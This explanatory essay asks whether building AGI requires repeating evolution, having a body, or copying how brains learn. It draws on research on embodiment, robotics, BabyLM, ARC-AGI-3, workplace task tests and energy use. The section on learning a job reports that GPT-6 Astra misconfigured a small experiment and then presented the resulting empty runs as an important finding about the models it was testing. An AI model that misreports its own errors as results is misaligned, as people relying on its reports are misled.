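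Backpropagation saves even more. In evolution, the only feedback on a random change is how well the animal and its descendants do. An engineer who adjusted one weight at a time to learn which way to move each would have to run a network with a trillion weights about a trillion times. Backpropagation gives the same information with roughly the computation of three runs. Yudkowsky guessed that training networks this way had cut the computation needed for AGI by ten orders of magnitude compared with evolution.

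Engineers can also copy a trained system exactly. Parents pass on their genes but not the contents of their brains, so every child has to learn to talk from the beginning. Copying doesn't shorten the original training, but it lets a company train a model once and then run as many copies as it has chips for. The company can also start the next round of training from the finished weights, and if that training goes wrong, it can go back to an earlier version and try something else.

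Finally, engineers can train a machine on human writing. In a few months, an LLM can learn about things that people took thousands of generations to discover.

### Whether text carries evolution's work

Human writing may be more a way to inherit evolution's results than a way to skip evolution. If Karpathy is right that LLMs are a distillation of human documents, then a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP reused some of the results of evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP rather than replacing that computation.

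The training run also reused knowledge that people had accumulated over human history. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived. If each brain had done 10²⁴ FLOP, the total would be 10³⁵, a billion times as much as the training run used. Many of these people died young and very few wrote anything that survives, but the writers depended on knowledge that others had passed on.

LLMs learn from human text, so their success doesn't prove that discovering intelligence from scratch takes little computation. Learning a theorem's proof from a textbook takes far less work than finding it. An alien engineer with the same chips and algorithms but no human text might need much more computation, and nobody knows how much more.

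Text gives LLMs only part of what evolution produced. It contains no usable instructions for growing a brain, which are in the genome, and it leaves out most of what people do without words, such as keeping their balance or judging how hard to grip an egg. If LLMs get evolution's work mainly through text, they should be better at skills people have written a lot about than at skills that are hard to put into words. This has broadly been true so far, as LLMs are much better at mathematics and programming than at housework.

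Engineers don't need to repeat evolution's search for abilities that machines can learn from text. For the remaining abilities, they may need other records of human behaviour, such as video, or machines that learn from their own experience.

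## Does understanding need a body?

LLMs are weakest at skills that are hard to put into words, as advocates of embodiment would expect. In their view, understanding depends on sensing and acting, so a model trained on text should do badly at tasks such as judging how an object feels or predicting where it will fall. More text should not help much, but senses and a body should. The opposing view is that text contains so much information about the physical world that a large enough model can work out most of the rest. If so, models should make fewer mistakes about the world as they grow.

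Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, argues that whether understanding needs a body should be settled by measurement. If nobody can find a difference between what a text-trained model and a model with senses have learned about a concept, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters.

Some early text models failed in the expected way. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, give the example of BERT, a Google model from 2018. When completing a sentence about hummingbirds, BERT assigned a probability of 0.47 that they are the largest birds in the world and 0.13 that they are the smallest.

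### How people and models rate words

The best-known comparison uses much larger models. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four LLMs rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales that thousands of people had already used. Seven scales cover qualities that aren't directly about the senses, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measure how much people experience something through a particular sense, and five measure how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body. For "flower", a model had to rate how much people experience it by smelling and how much by moving the torso.

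The researchers then checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. Testing four models on the seven non-sensory scales gave 28 comparisons.

| Kind of scale | Comparisons with no clear sign that the model agreed less |
|---|---|
| Not directly about the senses | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounts for all six successes in the last two rows. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned only from text. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), gives some of the correlations with people's average ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. GPT-3.5 scored 0.27 on how visual a word is, and GPT-4 scored 0.76. On actions with the foot and leg, they scored 0.38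 and 0.58. Both models scored above 0.90 on pleasantness.

GPT-4 improved most on the scales that are closely related to vision, which suggests that the images helped. How closely a scale is related to vision explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, but only 26% for Gemini's improvement over PaLM. The newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, and the companies have published few details, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of images.

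In a later experiment, *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested whether more text could help after all. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extra training on people's ratings of how strongly words are linked to the senses and the body. They then measured how closely the model matched people on which words have similar links, and the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Even a version trained only on Dutch ratings of the senses got better at rating English words for their links to bodily actions. But a version trained on questions and answers about the senses improved much less on the ratings, so the model may have learned more about how people fill in this kind of questionnaire than about the things the words describe.

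People and models differ more when nobody tells them which features to consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 LLMs abstract words such as "justice" and asked for whatever came to mind. The models produced more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. Their answers correlated with people's at 0.38 at most, while two groups of people would correlate at above 0.9. Larger models did no better. The embodied view predicts this pattern. But when the models had to rate words on scales for such features, they came within about 0.1 of the human level, and larger models did better. The models apparently have much of the relevant knowledge but don't bring it up the way people do. This is a real difference from human thinking, though it need not make a model worse at any task.

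### What people born blind know about light

If words can stand in for a missing sense, people who have never seen should know a lot about seeing. In *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) asked 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people to each rate how similar 2,041 pairs of verbs are in meaning. For verbs of seeing and of giving off light, the two groups' judgments were indistinguishable. Both groups distinguished a brief peek from a long stare, a dim glow from a bright blaze, and a steady blaze from a flash.

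Colour is harder for people born blind. When researchers ask sighted people how similar colours are, most give answers that form a wheel, with orange between red and yellow. Some people born blind give the same wheel, as Bedny and colleagues note in their review of earlier work, but others give very different answers. Inverse describes a study in which 20 blind and 20 sighted adults sorted animals. The two groups mostly did equally well at sorting by size, shape and skin texture, but the blind participants had significant difficulty sorting by colour.

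Yet people born blind understand how colour works. They expect two bananas to have the same colour and can explain why, according to the National Eye Institute (2021). They also make much the same guesses as sighted people about the colours of invented objects, based only on the kind of object. Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that this knowledge almost certainly comes from language. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people who lost their sight early also think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

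So language seems to teach the general principles of colour better than it teaches which animal is which colour. A larger model might do better on animal colours, because its training text contains far more about animals than any person hears. But people born blind can still touch, hear and move around. These studies show that a person can do without one sense, but not what would happen to a mind that never had any.

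### Could something think without any senses?

Philosophers have imagined minds that think without any senses. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, calls them pure thinkers. Uriah Kriegel's example is Zoe, who has no sensory experience and spends her time on mathematics. Chalmers thinks pure thinkers are possible, and that their thoughts could get content from the role they play in reasoning and still be true or false.

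If Chalmers is right, an LLM's lack of senses doesn't prove that it can't think. Other objections would remain, such as that it isn't conscious or doesn't intend to communicate anything. A thinker without senses might also excel at geometry but not know how hard to push a door. So even if a machine could think without senses, it might not be able to acquire the full range of human abilities.

The philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun argued for this second point in a 2022 essay on the limits of language. They described language as a highly compressed way to pass on information. Readers can fill in what a sentence leaves out because they already know how the world works, but a system that has only the sentences cannot. 蒋 describes a 2024 experiment that fits this argument, in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxis. The model could produce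 sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour, because it had no reliable map of the city. However, it had seen only directions, while a general LLM also learns from coordinates and from written descriptions of places and street plans.

Other text-trained models have picked up more of the world's structure than Browning and LeCun's argument would suggest. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) reviews several examples. In one, the numbers models use to represent colour words were arranged similarly to how people perceive the colours. In another, LLMs could extend spatial directions such as left and right to new cases.

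A narrower dispute is whether anything inside a text-trained model can refer to the world. Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think it can. They distinguish five kinds of grounding and consider reference the most important. On their account, a state inside the model can refer to lemons because people saw lemons and wrote about them, and training shaped the state to fit what they wrote. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that they also give a large role to later training on human feedback. When people reward accurate answers about lemons, they favour states that keep track of real lemons. Mollo and Millière don't claim that LLMs understand anything.

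Stevan Harnad, who named the symbol grounding problem, disagrees. In *Language writ large*, a paper built around a dialogue with ChatGPT, he argues that LLMs have no grounding in the senses or movement. He thinks some of their apparent good sense comes from constraints built into human language that show up only at a very large scale.

Harnad and his opponents disagree partly about whether an indirect connection to the world, through other people's senses and actions, is enough. This may be a deep question about meaning, but it matters less for AGI, because an engineer can test whether a model makes the right predictions without deciding what its states refer to.

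### What pictures add

Most leading LLMs are now trained on images as well as text. To find out how much this helps, Yang and colleagues wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining an experience. One asks whether your elbows are above or below your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. People scored 86%, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%. Yang and colleagues also compared four text models with versions that could also process images, which scored only 2.3 points higher on average. All these models are now old, and in each pair the developers had added vision to a model already trained on text.

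Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a much better controlled test in *More Than Seeing*. They trained pairs of models from scratch on the same text in the same order. One model in each pair also received the pictures that went with some of the text, while the other received meaningless padding instead. The researchers repeated this at six model sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active weights, and tested every model on text-only questions.

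The pictures made almost no difference to average scores on general language tests. On questions about space, the largest model scored 44.3% with pictures and 39.9% with the same text alone. The gains were most consistent in keeping track of where things are, following routes, and planning how to rearrange a stack of blocks. But the models without pictures also improved with size, from 15.1% to 39.9%. In this experiment, more capacity for learning from text helped spatial reasoning far more than pictures did.

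The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, found that GPT-6 Astra reasoned about two-dimensional space as well as people did (96.0% against 95.8%) and nearly as well about three-dimensional space (89.6% against 94.1%). It was much weaker at precise measurement, and its best reconstructions of three-dimensional scenes had about 2.3 times the error of a specialised program's.

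These models still struggle to predict what will happen next. *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) showed 30 models drawings of chain reactions, with ramps, seesaws and rows of dominoes, and asked which people in the scene would die once someone pushed a ball. The drawings come in pairs that differ in one detail, such as the width of a counterweight, and that detail decides whether one particular person survives. A model that misses the difference and gives the same answer for both drawings will be right about that person half the time. The best models were right 75% of the time, and they got everyone's fate right in both drawings for only about 40% of the pairs.

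Poor eyesight explains little of this. When Ferrara gave three Claude models the exact coordinates in words, they were right about the deciding person 60–64% of the time, compared with 57–59% from the pictures. Writing out the deciding calculation, with the numbers it needs, raised the strongest models to between 80% and 92%. The models could mostly use the right calculation but didn't come up with it themselves. (Some of the help came from the numbers, which include speeds that no still picture can show.)

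The results show that these models are weak at physical prediction, but not that a body would fix this. An advocate of embodiment could say that the models lack the feel for weight and momentum that children get from playing with blocks. However, Ferrara did not test any people, and many of us would also struggle to judge by eye whether a slightly wider counterweight will stop a seesaw from tipping.

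### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s Hans Moravec noticed that engineers could fairly easily get a computer to play checkers as well as an adult, but had great trouble getting a robot to see and move around as well as a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving are older skills, which evolution has refined for so long that we use them without noticing how difficult they are.

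Another possible explanation is that text contains little about physical skills. If missing data is the main problem, robots should improve quickly as engineers collect more, however old the skills are.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is meant to get around the shortage by building on a model that has already learned a lot. The American start-up Physical Intelligence builds its robot model π0.7 this way. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes its parts.

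1. The engineers take Gemma 3, a Google model with four billion weights that has learned from text and images. It can already recognise a dishwasher and make sense of a request to load one.
2. They attach a smaller network, with 860 million weights, that produces movements.
3. They train the combination on recordings of robots at work, which pair camera images and an instruction with the movements that followed.
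4. When the robot is working, the model takes in the latest images and the instruction. The smaller network starts from random numbers and refines them in several steps into a short series of motor commands. The robot carries these out, and the cycle starts again.

The company's earlier model, π0.5, could work in homes that were not in its training data. In April 2025 the founders put its success rate at 50% to 80% on tasks such as cleaning a kitchen, where earlier methods had been close to zero, according to TBPN Digest's *Physical Intelligence's PI05 robot can clean a home it has never seen* (2025). They wanted 98% to 99% before selling to consumers. That target is less fussy than it looks. If a chore has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, a robot that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the chore

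0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish 82% of the time.

A year later, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reported the "first signs" that a model could recombine skills from different tasks. The model operated unfamiliar kitchen appliances and folded laundry with a type of robot for which the company had no laundry recordings. Its success can depend heavily on how people phrase the instructions. BusinessGhana reports that in an early test with an air fryer, the robot's success rate rose from 5% to 95% after the researchers spent half an hour improving their explanation of the task. So the robot could already make the right movements and needed only better instructions.

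Robots are more reliable in workplaces, where the surroundings change less. Even there, they sometimes need help. Although one customer quoted by Physical Intelligence praises the improvement in each new model, it still has a team that steps in remotely when a robot gets stuck.

### Brooks and the missing sense of touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks predicted that today's humanoid robots will not become dexterous, despite the hundreds of millions of dollars, or perhaps billions, that investors are spending on their training. Much of that training relies on videos of people using their hands. A video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press, or the slight slip that makes someone grip a glass more tightly. People with numb fingers struggle even to button a coat. The human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, according to Fortune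 (2025), and nobody has collected touch data on anything like the scale of text or video.

Some of the evidence since then goes against Brooks. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that its models, as they grew larger, began to benefit from videos of people, and that a robot had managed a series of very difficult handling tasks after extra training. A camera can partly make up for a lack of touch, since a cloth visibly bends when a robot pulls on it. But small errors matter little in folding laundry, and these results don't show that a robot could find a key in a pocket. Brooks's argument is strongest for tasks like that, where the hand hides the object.

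If Brooks is right, engineers need touch sensors and a great many recordings from them, which would be a large practical obstacle to building useful robots. But that would not mean a machine needs hands to reason about law or chemistry.

### Which way the help has flowed

So far, language models have helped robots much more than robots have helped language models. π0.7 starts from a model that learned from the internet, and its builders want it to keep that knowledge. In May 2025 Physical Intelligence published a training method that preserves such knowledge while the model learns to control a robot. General-purpose models have also become good at tasks that once belonged to robotics. Rasheed and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra scored 82.3% on questions about what a robot sees and should do, compared with 78.5% for the previous best model, and succeeded in 78% of navigation tasks.

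Help would also run in the other direction if controlling a robot made a model better at reasoning about ordinary problems. The nearest evidence is the modest gain from pictures in *More Than Seeing*, which was limited to space and involved no action. The benefits of narrow training don't seem to spread far either. Four models specially trained on the layout of objects and scenes scored 24 to 31 points below GPT-6-Sol on *HumanPhys* (2026), a test of judging people's physical states from images, though GPT-6-Sol has many other advantages.

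This counts against the idea that engineers must build a body first and add language later, as Brooks recommended in 1991. It is weaker evidence that a body wouldn't help, because recordings of robots are scarce compared with text, so robot experience has had little chance to improve general reasoning.

### An experiment that would separate the sides

Researchers could extend the design of *More Than Seeing* from pictures to actions. They would train four kinds of model from scratch on the same text, with the same amount of computation:

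1. The first gets the text and meaningless padding.
2. The second also gets recordings from a robot's cameras and touch sensors.
3. The third gets those recordings together with the commands that moved the robot.
4. The fourth controls a robot itself and learns from what happens.

Comparing the last two would show whether it matters who chooses the actions. Richard Held and Alan Hein tried something similar with kittens in 1963. One kitten walked around inside a drum, and a harness carried a second kitten along with it, so both saw much the same things. Only the kittens that walked learned to guide their movements by sight in the normal way.

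All four kinds of model would then answer questions in text. Some would be about physical situations that nobody has written about, and others would be about subjects such as mathematics and law. The researchers would repeat this at many sizes and fit a curve to each kind of model's scores:

*S*(*N*) = *S*∞ − *k* × *N*^(−α)

Here *N* is the size of the model, *S*∞ is the score it approaches as it grows, and *k* and α describe how far below that score it starts and how quickly the gap shrinks. If understanding needs a body, the text-only models should level off below the human score, while the models that act should not. If a body only makes learning more efficient, all four should approach the same score, but the text-only models would need to be larger to score as well. The existing results aren't enough to tell which is true. The advantage from pictures was 0.3 points in the smallest model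 and 4.4 in the largest, but it rose and fell in between.

The answer could also differ by subject. Text-only models might level off on physical problems but keep improving in mathematics and law. Engineers would then need robots, or at least recordings from them, only for the part of human intelligence that deals with physical problems.

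## Do brains learn in ways current AI does not?

Even if a machine can manage without a body, people learn in ways that LLMs cannot easily match. They become fluent after hearing far fewer words than an LLM reads, they go on learning all their lives, and their brains run on about 20 watts. These advantages are now the strongest evidence for copying the brain. They show that it is possible to learn better than LLMs do, but the brain's way may not be the only way to do so.

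### A child's hundred million words

Children hear about 2 to 7 million words a year, according to the estimate used in *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure* (2023). By the age of 13, that comes to between 26 and 91 million. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its 2025 model Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that an LLM predicts. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so this is roughly 27 trillion words:

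27 trillion / 91 million ≈ 300,000

27 trillion / 26 million ≈ 1,000,000

Qwen3 was therefore trained on between 300,000 and a million times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard. But it also learned far more facts than any child, in 119 languages. A fairer test is to train a model on only as many words as a child hears and see what it learns.

Researchers have done this every year since 2023 in the BabyLM Challenge. Entrants train a language model on less than 100 million words, or less than 10 million in a harder version (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). One test pairs a grammatical sentence with a nearly identical ungrammatical one and checks whether the model assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. GPT-BERT, the best entry of 2024, got about 86% of these right after training on 100 million words, compared with about 89% for individual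 people. But on a test of basic knowledge about the world, it scored about 58%, where guessing would give 50%. The number of words a child encounters seems to be enough for a model to learn most English grammar, but not common sense.

The entrants improved their models mostly by ordinary engineering. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the most consistent gains in the 2023 round came from changes to the network's design and training objective, careful preparation of the text, and better settings. Teams also tried presenting the text in a planned order, but this made a significant difference in only one case. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that entries using more computation tended to score higher in the 2024 round, although all had the same word limit, and that no team beat the organisers' own models at learning from pictures and text together.

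Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University had more success with pictures in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024). They used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on and off between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covers about 1% of the child's waking hours. Their model turned each video frame and each remark someone made near the child into a list of numbers. Training made a frame's list and a remark's list more similar if the two came from the same moment, and less similar if they didn't.

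The researchers then gave the model a word, such as "ball", and four pictures. It chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they shuffled the remarks so that the words no longer matched the video, the score fell to 27%. A much larger model trained on 400 million captioned images scored only 67%.

So a general-purpose method can learn some first words from a small part of what one child sees and hears, without special rules for learning words. But the test covered only 22 words, and the model learned no grammar. People had also transcribed the speech, so the model didn't have to pick words out of a stream of sound, which a baby must do.

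### What the word count leaves out

Children take in much more than words. Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

That is about as much data as the text used to train a large LLM. If LeCun is right, children learn from a large amount of data. However, most of what the eyes send is repetitive, because a room looks much the same from one second to the next. Children born blind also learn to talk without any of this data, so although it may help explain how children learn about objects, it can't be what makes them so quick to learn language.

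Another reply is that people should not be compared with untrained networks. A teenager who learns a new game quickly already has years of experience, and a trained LLM can also learn quickly. In 2024 Google gave its model Gemini 1.5 a prompt containing a grammar book, a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences in Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. Without any change to its weights, the model translated English into Kalamang almost as well as a person who had studied the same material, though it was clearly worse in the other direction.

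On this view, pretraining stands in for both evolution and childhood learning. The genome is far too small to hold much knowledge, but it may supply good rules for learning, and an LLM would have to make up for their absence with more data. It is unclear whether evolution's contribution explains the whole gap.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, says that AI models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people" (Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, podcast interview, November 2025). He compares an LLM to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He expects a student who does well after only 100 hours to have the better career, because that student's ability will carry over to other work.

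Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so quickly. He thinks he could recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five, although he had spent most of his time at home. But our distant ancestors did no algebra or programming, and people learn these efficiently too. He infers that we have a better general method of learning than current AI, and not just useful knowledge from birth.

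The argument is reasonable, but people designed mathematical notation and programming languages to suit human minds, which may make mathematics and programming easier for us than their newness suggests. LLMs have also proved major theorems since the interview, so any weakness in how they generalise has not prevented them from doing original mathematics.

### What Sutskever and Marblestone think is missing

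People may learn partly by using what researchers call a value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps towards a solution and learn nothing until someone grades the solution. A chess player who loses a piece, however, can tell at once that something went wrong. Sutskever suspects that emotions provide some of these estimates in people. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions.

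Sutskever doesn't think a value function is the main thing missing, since a machine could learn the same things without one, only more slowly. He believes there is a deeper principle and calls people "a proof that it can be done", but says he can't discuss his idea freely, so outsiders can't judge whether it comes from the brain. He also says neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which could be an obstacle.

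Adam Marblestone heads the non-profit Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at DeepMind. In Patel's *Adam Marblestone*, an interview from December 2025, he says that AI researchers have paid too little attention to what the brain trains itself to do. An LLM in pretraining has one simple goal, to predict the next token. Marblestone suspects that evolution gave different parts of the brain many different goals that switch on at different ages, so that the brain in effect sets its own curriculum.

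He explains how this could work using Steven Byrnes's account of the brain, in which an innate steering system guides a part that learns from scratch. Suppose a child has an innate reflex to flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards them. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch, and it can use everything the child knows, including words. Later, hearing "there's a spider on your back" is enough to trigger the same reaction. Evolution only had to supply a crude detector for scuttling things, and learning extended the reaction to speech, which the detector can't process.

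Marblestone also thinks the cortex may be able to predict any part of its input from any other part, whereas an LLM normally predicts only what comes next. GPT-BERT took a small step in this direction by learning to fill in hidden words as well as predict the next one. Its success in the BabyLM Challenge is mild evidence that a richer training goal helps when data is limited.

Marblestone calls his view a hunch and says he doesn't know the answer. If he is right, the brain's list of goals would be very useful to engineers, but they might be able to write a good list of their own. To show that engineers need the brain's list, someone would have to train similar models on the same small amount of data with many different sets of goals, and find that only the models given goals taken from the brain reach a child's level.

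### Why new training can erase old skills

People also keep learning after childhood, usually without losing what they already know. This is difficult for neural networks. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to a number. When they trained it to add two, it soon forgot how to add one, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

It happens because a network uses the same weights for many skills. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error on the new task. The effect on an old task is approximately

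change in old error ≈ −η × (*g*ₒₗₔ · *g*ₙₑᵥᵥ)

where η is the size of the step and each *g* lists how quickly the error on that task rises as each weight increases. The dot means that one multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the step improves the old skill too. If it is negative, the step makes the old skill worse, and nothing in the procedure checks for this. Over thousands of steps, the damage adds up.

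The simplest remedy is to mix old examples into the new training, so that the network can't lower its total error by forgetting them. This works fairly well for a company that has kept its old data and is training a new version of a model. It is much less practical for a model meant to learn from each customer every day. The company would have to store separate weights for each customer or combine what all customers taught the model, including their mistakes and any sabotage.

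So engineers mostly leave the weights unchanged and give the model a memory outside them. The model can keep a long record of its work in the prompt, though this becomes expensive and prompts have a maximum length. Software can summarise the older parts to save space. The model can also write notes to a file and read them later. Notes work well for facts and instructions, but less well for skills that take practice, such as recognising when a draft is dull.

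However, a model can store some skills as programs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra wrote its own tools while it played an unfamiliar maze game. It began with a program for finding its way through the maze. When it met guards, it added rules for fighting. It then added a model of how patrols move and a tool for checking its predictions against what happened. Its weights didn't change, but by the end it had a working collection of skills for that game.

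### Learning an unfamiliar game

The game comes from the best-known test of how quickly a system can learn something new, which the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, launched in March 2026. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), players get no instructions and have to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan. The test's 135 games avoid language and outside knowledge. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people.

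The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at the launch. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%.

The results depend heavily on memory. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action in this setup. A company's own software can keep that reasoning and summarise it when it gets too long. The table combines the scores in ARC Prize's *Results* with standard-setup scores from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) and ARC Prize's report on Astra.

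| Model | Standard setup | Best score on ARC Prize's leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but it counts a game as solvable if at least two people finished it. A typical person would not necessarily solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public, who each had 90 minutes and a single attempt at each game. On the 25 games ARC Prize has published, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In one game, everyone who tried succeeded, while in another only 2 of 14 did.

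For each level, ARC Prize then took the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Astra needed fewer actions than this on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The number of actions measures how much experience a player needs, which is where people are supposed to have the advantage, and ARC Prize had expected them to keep it.

So a model with fixed weights can learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar world at least as efficiently as people do, if it can remember its own reasoning. This counts against the idea that quick learning needs constantly changing synapses. But these games have fixed rules and clear goals, and they take a person minutes rather than months. ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The organization plans a successor that will test whether AI can invent new ideas, which Faisal reports is due in early 2027.

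### Learning a job

A job is harder to learn than a game, because the rules are vaguer and a good employee gradually learns what colleagues consider good work. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). People graded the results against the requirements an employee would have to meet.

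In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models met 65% of the requirements. The paper points out that this is a failure, since someone has to find and fix all the mistakes. The models did better at programming and data analysis than at picking up patterns from examples. Claude Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphics but produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean and simple one. In a small experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

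Newer models still had the problem in November, when Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. But models had improved enough that Epoch had already dropped one chart-making task from the test, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

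These results fit the view that LLMs lack something people use to learn a job. Hassabis names continual learning, long-term planning and consistency as the main gaps, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. But the Epoch test can't distinguish among these gaps. Astra's mistake about the empty answers was poor judgment, and a model with a perfect memory could make it too. Epoch's employees also had months to learn its standards, while each model started with only the materials for one task. A more direct test would give a model and a new employee the same work and feedback for six months and compare how quickly each improves.

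Sutskever thinks this kind of learning should change what people mean by AGI. By his standard, a person isn't an AGI, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and depend on continual learning to get it. He imagines an AI like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Copies of it could learn different jobs at the same time and then combine what they know, which human brains can't do.

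If better memory files and summaries close the gap in Epoch's test, the brain's method wasn't necessary. If the gap remains, engineers will probably have to change the model's weights during use. They might still do this with backpropagation and stored examples, which is unlikely to be how the brain changes its synapses.

### What 20 watts buys

People often compare the brain's 20 watts with the electricity that a data centre uses, but the answer depends on what one counts. AI companies rarely publish the energy used to train their newest models. Meta's figures for an older one, the largest version of Llama 3.1 from 2024, are detailed enough for an estimate. Training took 30.84 million hours of work by chips that draw up to 700 watts each:

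30.84 million hours × 0.7 kilowatts ≈ 21.6 million kilowatt-hours

This estimate assumes the chips ran at full power and leaves out cooling, the rest of the computers and any earlier experiments. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years, so training the model took about 6,000 times as much energy.

The ratio has three causes. On Carlsmith's central estimate of how much computation a brain does, the model needed about 60 times as many operations as a brain performs in twenty years. Even at top speed, the chips use about 35 times as much energy per operation as a brain does. They also ran at only about a third of their top speed because they spent much of their time waiting for data. Multiplying these three factors gives roughly 6,000. A better learning method could reduce the number of operations, but the other two causes depend mostly on hardware.

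Once trained, a model can answer a question with less energy than a brain would use. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Google put the energy for a median text question to its Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours, including idle back-up machines and cooling but not training or the user's phone. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds, so the model uses less energy on a question that a person would have to think about for ten minutes. An agent that works on one task for hours uses far more energy than a single answer does. Training on the scale of Llama 3.1 would add about 0.2 watt-hours to each answer if spread over 100 billion questions.

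The price of playing these games is a poor measure of the energy used. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, but that was mainly for their time. It estimates that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000. It used games that ARC Prize had not published, of which there are at most 110, so it cost at least $170 a game. That price also covers chips, buildings and OpenAI's profit.

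Energy efficiency matters a great deal for a robot that carries its own battery, but needing a power station would not stop a system from being an AGI.

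## Has neuroscience improved AI?

Engineers can use the brain's advantages in learning and energy use only if neuroscientists find out where they come from. Supporters of brain-inspired AI say that neuroscience has already helped many times. Hassabis and colleagues wrote in 2017 that reinforcement learning and deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) "took root in ideas from neuroscience". Sceptics reply that AI researchers took only loose inspiration from the brain, and that most ideas went from engineering to neuroscience.

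### Five famous debts

Neuroscience's strongest claim to have improved AI is the artificial neuron. In 1943 McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of very simplified neurons could compute logical functions, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt described how such a network could learn from corrections. But backpropagation, which made it practical to train networks with many layers, is probably not how brains learn. Etter explains that it sends errors backwards using the same connection strengths that carried the signals forwards, while living synapses generally work in one direction. Engineers have tried more brain-like methods, such as feedback alignment, in which errors travel back through fixed random connections and the forward connections gradually adjust until those errors become useful. This works surprisingly well, but Etter still considers backpropagation the best method available.

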